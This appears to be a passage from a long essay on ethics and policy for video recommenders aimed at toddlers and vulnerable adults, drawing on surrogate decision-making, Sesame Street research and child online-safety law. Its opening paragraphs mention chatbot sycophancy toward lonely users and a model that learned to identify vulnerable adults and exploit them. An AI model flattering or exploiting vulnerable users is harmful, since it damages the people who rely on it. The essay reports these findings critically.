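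Leaving a chatbot can also be hard. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes some adults who noticed the flattery and went back to using the chatbot only for practical tasks, and another who wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." An adult can therefore gradually lose the ability to leave, whereas a two-year-old never had it and depends on someone else to take the toy away. Periodic reminders that the companion is a machine help only people who can understand and act on them. A time limit, like the one for minors that Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, works even for users who can't.

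Adults, unlike toddlers, have past values to consult. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment partly by whether people's judgments and actions fit their own values, which assumes that they have some. A few of the users they studied later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Someone recovering from a crisis can also compare what they did with what they value. For a person with advanced dementia, relatives can often describe what mattered to them for 50 years. This gives whoever decides for that person a starting point, though it doesn't settle every case, since a man who always despised talking machines may now enjoy one every afternoon. A two-year-old has no such history, and the child's later opinion of the toy will partly depend on having grown up with it.

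Competent adults also have a right to make bad choices, such as spending every evening being flattered by a chatbot, and a diagnosis does not remove that right for every decision. Any restriction has to fit the person, the decision and often the time of day. Putting a talking toy out of a two-year-old's reach at bedtime does not wrong the child, but a company that wrongly labels a healthy adult as vulnerable insults them and limits their freedom.

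Vulnerable adults are harder to protect than children in one respect. A toy maker knows that its users are children, but a general chatbot has to identify vulnerable adults from what they say. Williams and colleagues' model used this same skill to exploit them. Whether the skill protects or harms people depends on what the company rewards the model for. At the very least, the company could exclude user ratings from training when a conversation shows signs of a crisis.

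## Who can judge for the child, and by what standard?

A two-year-old has no past values for anyone to consult, so somebody else has to decide what the child should watch. *Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock, 1986), which discusses elderly people who can no longer make their own decisions, distinguishes the principles for choosing a surrogate (someone who decides on another person's behalf) from the principles that should guide the surrogate. The distinction matters for toddlers too. Parents may be the right people to decide even if they sometimes choose bad videos, and knowing which videos are good would not give a company the right to overrule them.

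### The case for caregivers

*Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (Diekema, 2004) gives four reasons why American law leaves most medical decisions about children to their parents. Most parents love their children and understand their particular needs. Parents are usually better placed than outsiders to weigh one family member's interests against another's. They are entitled to bring up their children by their own values. Families also need some freedom from intrusion to flourish.

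Knowing the child matters most with video. A father may know that his daughter is scared of dogs, sings the counting song in the bath and gets very upset if the tablet is turned off just before her nap. Very little of this appears in a viewing history. The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group points out that parents notice when a child is overexcited, tired or fixated on one thing, and step in.

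People can easily overestimate how well they know a relative's mind. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, cites several studies in which relatives who had not discussed the matter with an adult patient did little better than chance at predicting which treatments the patient would want. Brock still favors relatives, because nobody has shown that doctors or court-appointed lawyers predict any better. A similar argument for parents requires only that they judge videos better than the alternatives, one of which is a company that earns more when the child keeps watching.

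### What caregivers cannot see

Knowing their child doesn't help parents much if they don't know the videos. In the American survey by Common Sense Media, 62% of parents said they occasionally watched YouTube with their child, and 17% said so of TikTok. The survey was nationally representative and covered 1,578 parents of children aged eight or younger, according to *New data*, a newsletter article about it. "Occasionally" could mean five minutes a month, while the recommender picks new videos every day.

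Parents cannot always judge a video's quality by watching it. A mother can see that her son enjoys a counting song, but not whether another song would have taught him more. The advisory group warns that many commercial products claim to be educational and that parents struggle to tell which ones are. It asked England's Department for Education to help them.

Parental controls let a parent make some of these decisions in advance by restricting what a device can show. The advisory group recommends them and warns that they can fail, but gives no figure for how many parents use them. One mother of a two-year-old told its interviewers that she had set up filters and still found "things that are coming up on their screens that I'm unhappy with".

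A single figure for the use of parental controls would not show whether parents are limiting engagement optimization, because a filter that blocks sex and violence still lets through a loud, empty video about surprise eggs. A survey would have to ask separately about turning off autoplay, setting a timer and allowing only approved videos.

### Income, time and respite

Two-year-olds in the poorest fifth of English families average 179 minutes of screen time a day, and those in the richest fifth average 97, according to the advisory group. The American survey found a similar gap among children up to eight, who averaged 228 minutes in lower-income households and 112 in higher-income ones. According to a UCL news release on the English study, children in more disadvantaged families also spent less time with books.

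The gap is much smaller among babies. EPI reports that English nine-month-olds who used screens averaged 42 minutes a day in low- or middle-income families and 36 minutes in the highest-income families. Most of the gap therefore seems to emerge after nine months, perhaps because a toddler who can walk needs more watching while a parent does something else.

A shortage of time and help may explain much of the gap in screen time between poorer and richer families, so the gap doesn't have to mean that poorer parents have worse judgment. Richer parents can pay for childcare when they need time for other things. Among the babies who used screens, those with one parent at home averaged 47 minutes a day, compared with 39 for those with two. The Independent reported that two-year-olds whose parents had symptoms of depression also watched more. A single mother told the advisory group's interviewers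 that her two-year-old watched television while she cooked dinner, and another parent found it much easier to dress a three-year-old with the television on.

That half hour is valuable. A toddler is safer in front of a cartoon than beside a hot stove, and a parent who has rested is likely to be more patient at bedtime. The parent's rest also matters even when the child gains nothing from it.

Ethicists disagree about whether a surrogate may consider other people's interests. Brock argues that if relatives decide only because they know the patient best, they should give those interests the same weight the patient would have. A toddler would give a tired parent's interests very little weight. But Brock also describes another reason to let relatives decide, that the decision affects them more than anyone except the patient. Diekema goes further for children and accepts that parents may sometimes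 put the family first. Driving a child to Starbucks exposes the child to a small risk so that the parent can get coffee, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong.

A parent's need for respite justifies some screen time, but not every video. If two cartoons would each occupy a child for 30 minutes, a father who wants to cook has no reason to pick the worse one. His interests conflict with the child's only if the better cartoon would hold the child's attention for less time, say ten minutes instead of 30. That may happen often, because the videos that are hardest to turn away from keep children quiet the longest. A service could ease the conflict by offering gentle programs that last as long as it takes to cook dinner and then stop.

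### What would the child have wanted?

Surrogates for adults who have lost the ability to decide usually begin with substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If a woman with dementia always hated daytime television, her son has a good reason to turn it off. The surrogate turns to the patient's best interests only when nobody can work out what the patient would have wanted.

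Courts have sometimes applied substituted judgment to people who were never able to decide for themselves. In 1977, Massachusetts's highest court used it for Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukemia and a lifelong, severe intellectual disability. In a phrase Diekema quotes from the case, the surrogate had to "don the mental mantle of the incompetent". Diekema finds it questionable to extend the standard this way and argues that it cannot reasonably apply to young children.

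Suppose we ask what a three-year-old would choose to watch if she could reason like an adult. If she knew only the relevant facts, such as that a cartoon would leave her easily distracted for half an hour, she would probably still want it, because three-year-olds don't care about their concentration. If she also had adult concerns, her choice would depend on which adult's concerns she had. A musician might imagine a daughter who would choose a concert, and a football fan one who would choose a match. A son who misjudges what his mother wanted before she had dementia can find his mistake in her old letters, but no evidence could show that the musician was wrong.

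In 1990, the Illinois Supreme Court faced this problem with twins aged three and a half. Their father wanted doctors to test them as possible bone-marrow donors for their half-brother, who had leukemia, and their mother refused. The court could not determine what children so young would decide if they were competent, so it considered their best interests instead and declined to order the tests.

A parent could instead ask what the child will think at 25. The question is useful for anything the adult is likely to regret, such as losing a skill. But as with talking toys, growing up with unboxing videos may shape the adult's opinion of them.

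### Best interests

Diekema quotes Buchanan and Brock's definition of the best interests standard as "acting so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". A surrogate can apply this standard to someone with no settled values, because the surrogate considers the person's welfare instead of their wishes.

Diekema's main objections to the best-interests standard are that people disagree about what is good for a child and that parents can't be expected to always do what is best. When Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion for their child, they may sincerely believe they are saving the child from something worse than death. Few people think parents must send every child to the best elementary school. Taken literally, the standard would also require a parent to find the best available video for every half hour of viewing, and to consider whether another activity, such as a walk,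 would be better.

*The best interest standard and children* (Bester, 2019) replies that such objections are aimed at misuses of the standard or at a version nobody seriously defends. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman, whom Diekema quotes, interprets the standard as requiring a wise choice among the alternatives, given how family members' lives are connected. Diekema thinks this is no longer a best interests standard. The disagreement is partly about words, because a parent can aim for what is best even if no one else is entitled to enforce it. *When Parents and Providers Disagree* distinguishes the standard we ask people to follow when they decide for children from the standard for overruling them.

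It would be absurd to expect a parent who is cooking dinner to choose the best available video, but ranking systems are built to make that choice. A recommender already compares hundreds of videos each time it fills a screen, and it has to put one of them first. Engineers know how to rank videos by a given measure, but they lack a good measure of what is best for the child.

### The harm threshold

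Diekema proposes a different test for when the state may overrule parents. The question is whether their decision creates a significant risk of serious harm compared with the other options. The proposal has eight conditions, and the state should intervene only if all of them hold:

- The parents' refusal of treatment puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
- The harm is imminent.
- The treatment is necessary to prevent it.
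- The treatment has proven effective.
- The treatment is not seriously dangerous itself, and its balance of benefits and burdens is much better than that of the parents' choice.
- No less intrusive option would prevent the harm.
- The state would intervene in all similar cases.
- Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

A life-saving blood transfusion easily meets these conditions. Chemotherapy for Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware with lymphoma, was a harder case because the treatment was dangerous and offered him less than a 40% chance of survival. The state's supreme court let his parents refuse it.

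Ordinary screen time falls far short of the significant risk of serious harm that Diekema's test requires before the state can overrule parents. Its average effects are small and uncertain, any damage is gradual, and no trial has shown that cutting screen time improves young children's development. Under this test, the state should leave almost all decisions about cartoons to parents, though it can still offer advice. Diekema concedes that "significant" and "serious" need interpretation, but argues that they at least direct attention to the right question.

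Parents get wide latitude because they love and know the child, have to balance the needs of a whole family, and need some privacy to do it. None of this is true of a video company, so it shouldn't get the same latitude. When it recommends a worse video to keep a toddler watching longer, saying that this does no serious harm is a poor defense.

### The right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Adults keep certain rights "in trust" for a child who cannot use them yet. For example, a two-month-old cannot walk down the street, but someone who cut off the baby's legs would already be violating the baby's right to walk there later. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that the trustee protects these rights partly from the child, who might otherwise throw them away.

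*The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) distinguishes three versions of the right. In the strong version, adults must keep open as many of the child's options as possible. In the moderate version, they must protect a reasonable range of skills and options. In the weak version, they only have to let the child develop the capacities that adults need to make their own choices.

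The strong version of the right to an open future has absurd results. Millum imagines a mother who takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons. She closes off some of his options, but she hardly violates his rights. The moderate version is more sensible, but someone has to decide which options matter, and Millum finds no method for this in Feinberg's essay. In a second article, *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that claims to this right are justified only to the extent that they rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

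Millum's argument suggests that the ideal of an open future is the wrong basis for objecting to a recommender that narrows children's tastes. Adults have no right that others refrain from influencing their preferences, so influencing a child's preferences cannot violate such a right in advance. The method of influence can still be wrong, as when Millum's car salesperson uses hidden techniques to trigger automatic responses. A thumbnail designed to catch a toddler's eye is not very different. But the salesperson gets adults to act against their better judgment, and a two-year-old has very little judgment to bypass, so the main objection to the thumbnail has to be that it leads to something bad for the child.

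### Does enjoyment count for more in childhood?

An afternoon of laughter is good for a four-year-old even if it has no effect on the child at 14. Adults who make decisions about children may overlook this because they tend to think of childhood as preparation.

The philosopher Anthony Skelton argues that young children fare well when they are happy in things worth being happy about, such as play, learning and loving relationships. In his view, a violin lesson that a child hates does not make the child's life go better at the time, and neither does delight in something worthless.

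One objection is that pleasure seems good for a small child whatever its source. If a toddler squeals with joy at a video of slime, it isn't obvious why the joy should count only if slime is worth enjoying. Another is that somebody has to decide what belongs on the list of worthwhile things. Andrée-Anne Cormier and Mauro Rossi question the broader assumption that children need their own theory of well-being, and defend using the same one for children and adults.

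These philosophers can all agree that a child's present happiness counts for something and that watch time is a poor measure of it. The experiments on fantastical cartoons are therefore incomplete, because they show a possible harm but not the enjoyment that might outweigh it.

### Permission and assent

Researchers who study children need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's assent. US federal rules define assent as a child's affirmative agreement to take part and specify that "mere failure to object" is not enough. Ethics boards decide which children are capable of assent, considering their age, maturity and state of mind. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement on research ethics, adds that researchers should respect the dissent of people who cannot consent.

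With autoplay, a child who does nothing appears to have agreed. A two-year-old's tap on a bright picture is weak assent, because the child has no idea what will follow. Asking for a particular song or choosing between two shows that a parent has described is better evidence. A four-year-old can also understand "two more, and then we stop". A parent's click on a consent form, which privacy law often requires, gives permission but not the child's assent.

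Toddlers are much better at expressing dissent than agreement. They push the tablet away, cover their ears, cry or leave the room. Respecting these refusals carries little risk, because stopping a cartoon is almost never dangerous in the way stopping medical treatment can be. A sensible service would take signs of refusal seriously and not treat continued watching as evidence of agreement.

Dissent in research protects people from having something done to them, but doesn't entitle them to continue. A child who loves the games in a psychology experiment still has to go home when it ends. A child who screams when the tablet goes off is also objecting, and parents can treat the end of screen time the same way. They can still take the distress seriously by warning the child beforehand or choosing a program with a natural ending.

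### One cartoon under every standard

Suppose a three-year-old watches a 20-minute fantastical cartoon every afternoon while her father cooks. She laughs throughout and acts out the story afterwards. She is then more distractible than usual for a while (assume half an hour), but there is no lasting effect.

| Standard | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment | None | She has no settled values to work from |
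| Best interests, taken literally | Replace the cartoon if anything better is available | A comparison with every alternative |
| Best interests, as a wise choice | Allow it | Whether her delight and her father's time outweigh half an hour of distraction |
| Harm threshold | Leave it to her father | No serious harm is likely |
| Open future | Allow it | She loses no capacity and no important option |
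| Happiness in worthwhile things | Allow it | Whether a funny, imaginative story is worthwhile |
| Assent and dissent | Allow it if she asks for it, and stop if she turns away | What she does |

Most of the standards permit the cartoon, but they lead to different conclusions when the details change. If she had a speech-therapy session straight afterwards, it would be in her best interests to watch the cartoon at another time, but under the harm threshold the decision would still be her father's. If instead another cartoon were just as funny and had no aftereffect, only the literal version of best interests would require a switch. It would be unreasonable to blame her father for not finding the other cartoon, but it would be inexcusable for a recommender to put the worse one first if it had both in its catalog and data on the difference.

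Now suppose she watches alone for three hours a day, mostly on autoplay, and no longer laughs. A change would be in her best interests, and any view that values her happiness would also support one, since she no longer seems happy. Her situation would probably still not meet the harm threshold for state action against her father.

The appropriate standard depends on who is deciding. Parents should make a reasonable choice that takes the whole family into account. The state should overrule them only to prevent serious harm. A company that chooses videos for small children should aim for the children's best interests, including their enjoyment, because it has to rank the videos anyway and, unlike parents, doesn't have to balance a child's interests against the rest of the family's.

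### Is this paternalism?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill, its best-known opponent, held that preventing harm to others is the only proper reason to use power over people against their will, but he explicitly exempted children. Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which restricts choices that are not really voluntary or informed, from hard paternalism, which overrides choices that are. Turning off autoplay for a two-year-old is at most soft paternalism. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, argues that the principled objections fail even against hard paternalism, but limiting a toddler's cartoons can be defended without accepting that conclusion.

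Parents have a better complaint, because they are competent adults and outsiders are telling them how to bring up their children. This is not strictly paternalism, since the outsiders are trying to protect the child, but it can still be disrespectful and can override values that parents are entitled to pass on. The complaint is more serious when parents have less choice. Advice and easily changed default settings leave the decision with them, but a ban does not.

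Ranking by engagement also interferes with parents' decisions, because with any recommender, someone outside the family decides how to order the videos. A company that switched from watch time to a measure of children's welfare would interfere no more than it already does.

### Whose idea of childhood?

Critics could also argue that "welfare" means whatever educated professionals like. Eight of the advisory group's ten members are professors, and the group favors slow scenes, simple backgrounds and repetition. When Woods and colleagues scored toddlers' videos, they apparently took off a point for toys, treats and parties, though many families would consider these part of a good birthday.

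Poorer families would also find the advice harder to follow. To reach the recommended hour a day, the average two-year-old in the poorest fifth of English families would have to give up 119 minutes of screen time, compared with 37 minutes in the richest fifth. The poorer parents would have to fill more than three times as much time, probably with less money and help.

But the advisory group drew on interviews with 32 families who varied in income, ethnicity and first language, and many of the parents asked for recommended time limits. They also wanted advice that was practical and non-judgmental and that accepted screens as a normal part of life. The interviews can't show how common these wishes are, but they make it hard to dismiss all guidance as a middle-class imposition, and it would be condescending to assume that poorer parents don't want it.

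The best protection against imposing one class's tastes is to keep the list of goals short. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Diekema cites, suggested that people who decide for children should preserve goods such as liberty, health and opportunity, which anyone would want whatever life they later chose. For a video service, a comparable list might include sleep, language, safety and enjoyment. Nearly all parents want these for their children, although they may disagree about how to weigh them. Any test of language would have to count the words a child knows in Polish or Urdu as well as in English. Families could decide the rest, including how much silliness, religion, princesses or branded toys they want, through settings that take a minute to change.

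Parents with a range of incomes should help write the list. Who has to do the work of meeting its standards also matters. Better recommendations would improve the 179 minutes that a child in a poorer family already watches, without requiring a single mother to find another two hours in her day.

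## What happened when children's television was designed to teach?

To rank videos by what is best for children, a company needs a way to find out how each video affects them. The makers of *Sesame Street* worked on this problem for more than a year before the show first aired in November 1969. A new organization, the Children's Television Workshop, produced it to prepare three- to five-year-olds for school, especially those from poor families. According to Education Week (1995), researchers have studied it more than perhaps any other children's show.

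### Goals before scripts

*Guidelines for Better Children's Television Programming* (Horne, 1973) gives a producer's account of how the Workshop made the show. In the summer of 1968, psychologists, teachers, writers and filmmakers met for five three-day seminars to suggest what it should teach. By the end of the year, the staff had turned their suggestions into a list of testable goals. One goal was that a child could recite the alphabet, because "knows the alphabet" is too vague to check. Another was that a child shown two groups of coins could point to the one with two pennies.

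The scriptwriters and the outside evaluators worked from the same list, so the evaluators could test what the writers had tried to teach. The Workshop's researchers also gave the writers a book of teaching ideas. One idea for helping children understand other points of view was to put several characters in the same situation and have each react differently.

### The distractor method

Children at home could turn away or switch to a cartoon on another channel, so the show could not teach them unless it held their attention. Edward Palmer, the Workshop's head of research, measured attention with what the staff called the distractor method. One child at a time sat three or four feet from a television playing the program. A second screen of about the same size stood beside it, at an angle of about 45 degrees, and showed color slides. The researchers recorded when the child looked at the television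 and when the child looked away.

The slide show started at a different slide for each child, so no moment of the program always competed with the same picture. The researchers combined the records of many children to get an attention score for every 7.5 seconds of the program. In one episode, the scores for whole segments ranged from 53, for a street scene with some boxes, to 96, for a cartoon about the letter V. That cartoon had scored only 60 when it first appeared in the episode. Two other V cartoons also scored higher the second time.

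*Sesame Street*'s producers wanted children's attention as much as any commercial studio does, and they tested for it in a way very similar to Moonbug's later test of *CoComelon*. But the Workshop also tested whether the children had understood what they watched.

### Amused but none the wiser

The researchers tested comprehension in several ways. They froze the picture and asked a child why something was there or what would happen next, or replayed a segment without sound and asked the child to explain it. They also questioned children after a viewing.

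In 1970 researchers showed 26 children three comic sketches about a couple, Larry and Phyllis, who fail to cooperate. The children were mildly amused but did not learn what cooperation meant, and many couldn't say the word. The researchers advised the writers to say the word clearly and to show why cooperating was the best way to solve the problem.

A 1973 test with ten children compared several segments. In one, a number 9 tries the wrong houses before it finds the one marked 9, and seven of the children could say which house was right. In another, an emperor complains that his new gong is too loud or too quiet. The ringing and a salesman who hits his head fascinated most of the children, but few followed the story. Horne calls this a problem of internal compatibility, meaning how well the entertainment and the lesson work together. Children had to think about the number to enjoy the story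 about the houses, but they could enjoy the gong without listening to the emperor.

These tests were quick and small. Horne acknowledges that children who expect questions probably learn more than they would at home, and that the Workshop had not properly validated most of its findings. The producers were also free to ignore the findings. But a test with ten children showed that the gong sketch had failed, which might not have been clear from an attention score alone.

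### Did the viewers learn more?

The Workshop hired the independent Educational Testing Service (ETS) to evaluate the first season. ETS tested 1,124 children beforehand and 943 of them again afterwards (Ball and Bogatz, 1970, *The First Year of Sesame Street*). Time magazine reported that disadvantaged children who seldom watched gained 9%, while those who watched more than five times a week gained 24%. But the children who watched most may have had keener parents, which could explain some of the difference. ETS had tried to avoid this problem by encouraging a randomly chosen group to watch, but the show was so popular that many of the other children watched it too.

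*Early Childhood Education by MOOC* (Kearney and Levine, 2016) describes the second evaluation, which had a better design. ETS chose low-income families who could not receive the show, gave a random group of them cable television or a converter for their set, and encouraged them to watch. These children's scores on a standard vocabulary test rose by 1.7 points over the year, while the other children's fell by 3.7. The 5.4-point difference is 0.36 standard deviations, a large effect for an educational program, but about two-thirds of it came from the decline in the comparison group. The decline may be real, since the test compares children with others of the same age and poor children often fall further behind as they grow. Still, the result is less secure than if the viewers' scores had risen by 5.4 points.

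Thomas Cook and colleagues reanalyzed the ETS data in a 1975 book and argued that much of the benefit came from ETS's encouragement of parents. A mother who hears that letters matter may start teaching them herself. Buckingham's history of the dispute, *Measuring and debating effectiveness*, reports that Cook's team found that children who watched without encouragement gained only in recognizing letters and numbers and in "relation skills", and that these gains were small or not statistically significant. Disadvantaged parents whom ETS had encouraged also spent less time reading with their children, so even a good program may displace something valuable.

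Cook's team also thought *Sesame Street* was probably widening the gap between rich and poor children, because better-off children were more likely to watch and had more help at home. ETS replied that closing the gap had never been a goal, which Buckingham finds implausible because the Workshop had often said it was. Joan Ganz Cooney, the show's founder, said in 1998 that it had raised both groups but could not close the gap "because everyone was running faster".

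### Using bad reception as an experiment

Kearney and Levine looked for effects on a whole generation. In many places, *Sesame Street* aired only on a UHF channel. UHF signals were harder to receive than VHF signals, and in 1969 only 54% of homes with a television had a set that could pick up UHF. About a third of Americans therefore couldn't get the show at first, for technical reasons that should have had little to do with how well local children were doing. Kearney and Levine compared counties with better and worse reception, and within each they compared children who were below school age in 1969 with children who had started school before the show began.

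By 1980, about 20% of the children in the sample were in a lower grade than expected for their age. A 30-point increase in the share of homes that could receive the show reduced this figure by 3.2 percentage points. That increase is roughly the difference between a county with weak reception and one with strong reception. The effect was greater for boys and in poorer counties, which is some evidence against the fear that the show widened the gap.

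This effect looks too large. Kearney and Levine's audience data suggest that a 30-point increase in coverage would add about 17 viewers per 100 young children. If only those 17 benefited, the show would have kept nearly one in five of them from falling behind. Yet Kearney and Levine's rough calculation from the ETS vocabulary scores predicts that watching would help only about one child in 80. Some of the difference could come from occasional viewers whom the ratings missed, but some could come from other changes that happened to favor counties with good reception.

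Kearney and Levine found that Sesame Street had no clear effect on finishing high school or on test scores at the end of it. The published version of their study, *Early Childhood Education by Television* (2019), describes the long-term estimates as generally imprecise. The show cost about $5 per child per year in 2016 dollars, so it did not need large effects to be worthwhile.

### Fifteen countries

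Many countries have their own versions of *Sesame Street*, with local characters and goals. *Effects of Sesame Street* (Mares and Pan, 2013) combined 24 studies of more than 10,000 children in 15 countries outside the United States. Watching more was associated with scores 0.29 standard deviations higher on average, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 62nd. The average difference was 0.28 standard deviations for letters, numbers and similar skills, 0.34 for knowledge about subjects such as health and nature, and 0.19 for social reasoning and attitudes.

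Sesame Workshop, as the organization is now called, commissioned the review and 17 of the 21 reports in it, but agreed not to restrict what Mares and Pan published. Six other reports lacked the statistics Mares and Pan needed, and most of these six had found significant effects on only a minority of outcomes. Some of the effects in the average come from comparing children with themselves at an earlier age, so part of the improvement may be ordinary growing up. 3ie, an organization that appraises research on international development, gives *Effects of Sesame Street* a confidence rating of "Low".

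Despite these weaknesses, studies with different designs all suggest that children learned from *Sesame Street*. The best-supported benefit is a modest gain in knowledge of the letters, numbers and facts it set out to teach. It is much less certain whether the gain lasts beyond the early school years.

### The same episode five days running

In *Blue's Clues*, a later American program, a presenter and the children at home solved puzzles using clues left by a dog. According to Tes, a magazine for teachers, the presenter paused after asking a question for much longer than an adult would, and the channel, Nickelodeon, showed the same episode every day for a week.

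Nickelodeon also paid for research on this repetition, including Crawley's *The Effects of Repeated Viewing on Preschool Children's Attention to Television* (1998). *Attentional Inertia in Children's Extended Looking at Television* (2018) summarizes an experiment, published by Crawley and colleagues in 1999, in which three- to five-year-olds watched the same episode on five consecutive days. As the week went on, only the five-year-old boys looked at the screen less, and only slightly, while all the children talked to the television, pointed and laughed far more.

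Tes reports that children also got better at answering the program's questions over the five viewings. This is a secondhand account of the company's own findings, and the children may have remembered the answers. A stronger test would give them a new puzzle that they could solve in the same way.

Looking time hardly changed across the five viewings, but the children's behavior changed a great deal. If a video site optimized for engagement and recorded only minutes watched, its data would be almost identical for all five viewings. The data would not distinguish a child who was shouting out the answers on Friday from one who had stared silently all week. A recommender that always moved on to something new might also end the repetition too soon. But *Blue's Clues* gave children something to work out, and replaying a video without any such content would probably teach them little.

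### Educational in name

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Science in Educational Media*, many producers of educational media use little or no research, perhaps only checking whether children like a pilot episode.

Programs designed to teach do not always succeed. Four-year-olds in Lillard and colleagues' experiment did no better after watching *Martha Speaks*, a vocabulary cartoon, than after *SpongeBob*, and did not learn the words it was meant to teach. However, Kearney and Levine cite other randomized experiments in which *Martha Speaks* and similar programs improved test scores. Lillard's team used a single 22-minute viewing, which may be too little to teach new words. A cartoon could also teach vocabulary over several weeks and still leave children distractible after each episode, so a fair evaluation would have to measure both.

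Videos sold as educational for babies have a worse record. Mares and Pan cite three studies suggesting that television and DVDs do children under two little good and may do some harm. One followed 51 children from six to 30 months of age and found that those who watched *Sesame Street* early had slightly smaller spoken vocabularies. That correlation doesn't prove that the show held them back, but it gives parents no reason to start early. *Sesame Street* also did little for children older than its intended audience. Five- to seven-year-olds in isolated, low-income communities in Canada watched it at school for two years with very little benefit. An "educational" label is therefore of limited use unless it includes the intended age.

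### What a recommender would have to do without

No one has compared *Sesame Street* with a version made without written goals or tests on children, so we don't know how much each part of the method contributed. But the failed sketches suggest the tests were useful, because experienced writers and producers had expected the sketches to work.

The Workshop's funding probably helped too. Ball and Bogatz write that public and private agencies set it up mainly to educate. Brookings' *Sesame Street* (2016) lists a similar mix of funders for the international versions, including governments, foundations, aid donors and companies, and gives the Bangladeshi version's budget as $17.85 million over ten years. The Workshop always faced some commercial pressure, since a popular show sells more books and toys, and licensing pays for 30% of the Mexican version. But it did not earn more for each extra minute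 a child watched.

A recommender for young children normally lacks these advantages. Its engineers have no list of what a child should be able to do after watching. YouTube's quality principles for children's videos come closest, but they are too general to test a child on.

Testing every video on children would also be impractical. If each test needed only ten children, as the gong sketch's did, a channel that posts 50 videos a day would need 500 children a day. When a segment failed, the Workshop's writers could revise it. A recommender can only show a bad video less often, which leaves the maker to guess why. *Sesame Street* also ended after an hour, while autoplay keeps starting new videos.

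A recommender has one advantage over broadcast television, which has to show every child the same program. It could give counting songs to a child who already knows the alphabet and letter songs to one who doesn't. This would require data on what each child had learned, which a record of minutes watched doesn't provide.

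## What does the law require, and does it fit children under five?

The main laws on children's internet use mostly regulate what data a recommender may use, a child's default settings, and when a parent must consent. A company can often obey these rules and still rank videos by expected watch time. The laws don't require video companies to test what children learn from their videos, just as no law required the Children's Television Workshop to test what children learned from *Sesame Street*.

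| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main demands on a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on protecting minors | Voluntary, but the Commission's benchmark for compliance | Prefer explicit signals; autoplay off by default |
| UK Children's Code | In force since 2020 | Put the child's best interests first; profiling off by default |
| UK Online Safety Act | Child-safety duties in force since July 2025 | Keep listed kinds of harmful content out of children's feeds |
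| US children's privacy rule (COPPA) | In force, amended in 2025 | Parental consent before collecting data from under-13s, with exceptions |
| California's SB 976 | District court refused to block it; appeal pending | No personalized feed for minors without parental consent; one hour a day by default |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 | No personalized feed for minors without parental consent |

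### Explicit signals from a child who cannot read

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms that minors can use to give those minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on how to do this. Companies do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission will use them to judge compliance with the Act, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025).

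The Commission wants recommenders for minors to prioritize explicit signals, such as surveys, chosen topics and presses of "not interested". A company should use implicit signals, such as viewing time and clicks, only after assessing whether this is in the child's best interests. It should not collect so much behavioral data that it captures most of what the child does on the platform. Children should also be able to reset their recommendations permanently. The Commission comes closest to regulating what a recommender optimizes for when it asks companies to consider children's age group in defining the recommender's objectives.

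A 14-year-old who is tired of diet videos can use these controls, but a preference for explicit signals may change nothing for a three-year-old. Suppose a site's ranking gives explicit signals 90% of the weight and predicted watch time 10%. A child who has never rated anything has the same explicit score for every video, so predicted watch time determines the whole order, and it would still do so if the explicit share were 99%. The site could use predicted ratings instead, but it would have to learn those from older people's ratings.

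The best-interests assessment therefore matters more for toddlers than the preference for explicit signals. *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), by the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, interprets the guidelines as allowing implicit signals only when they are in the child's best interests. The Commission uses looser wording, asking companies to have "assessed whether" they are. A company could argue that using watch time serves a toddler's interests because it is the best available evidence of what the toddler enjoys. This argument is not absurd, but it is weak when applied to a toddler's sleep and language.

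A parent could give the explicit signals instead. The Commission defines these signals as feedback from users, without mentioning parents, although it wants companies to consult guardians when they test recommenders.

Turning autoplay off by default suits small children much better, because it requires nothing from the child. The Commission notes that most people never change default settings. A parent who is cooking dinner has a good reason to turn autoplay back on, but at least the parent then makes a decision.

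### Britain's two sets of rules

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the Children's Code for online services that under-18s are likely to use. The official text, *Age appropriate design*, contains 15 standards and makes the child's best interests the primary consideration in design. Under one standard, companies should switch profiling off by default and allow it only with measures that protect children from harmful effects.

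The nudge standard in the ICO's draft *Age appropriate design code for public consultation* would have stopped companies from using design tricks to get children to "extend their use". The final version, in the ICO's *Nudge techniques*, is mainly about privacy choices. The ICO kept some advice on engagement in the code's section on detrimental use of data, where it tells companies to avoid autoplay driven by a child's personal data. A site that autoplays whatever holds children's attention longest on average, without using the individual child's data, would not obviously go against that advice.

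The Online Safety Act concerns harmful content more than data. Companies must assess the risks to children, including those from features such as autoplay that affect how much children use a service. They must also protect children from material such as pornography, encouragement of self-harm and serious violence. This protection matters for the rare frightening video, but a dull surprise-egg compilation falls outside the listed categories. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, also expects some large services to let children give negative feedback on recommendations, but a three-year-old cannot do that.

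### "Addictive feeds" in California and New York

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, bars companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. A feed counts as addictive if it selects or ranks media posted by users based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The definition does not depend on whether anyone finds the feed hard to leave. The exceptions include media the user has expressly requested and the next video in a creator's existing series, if that video does not play automatically.

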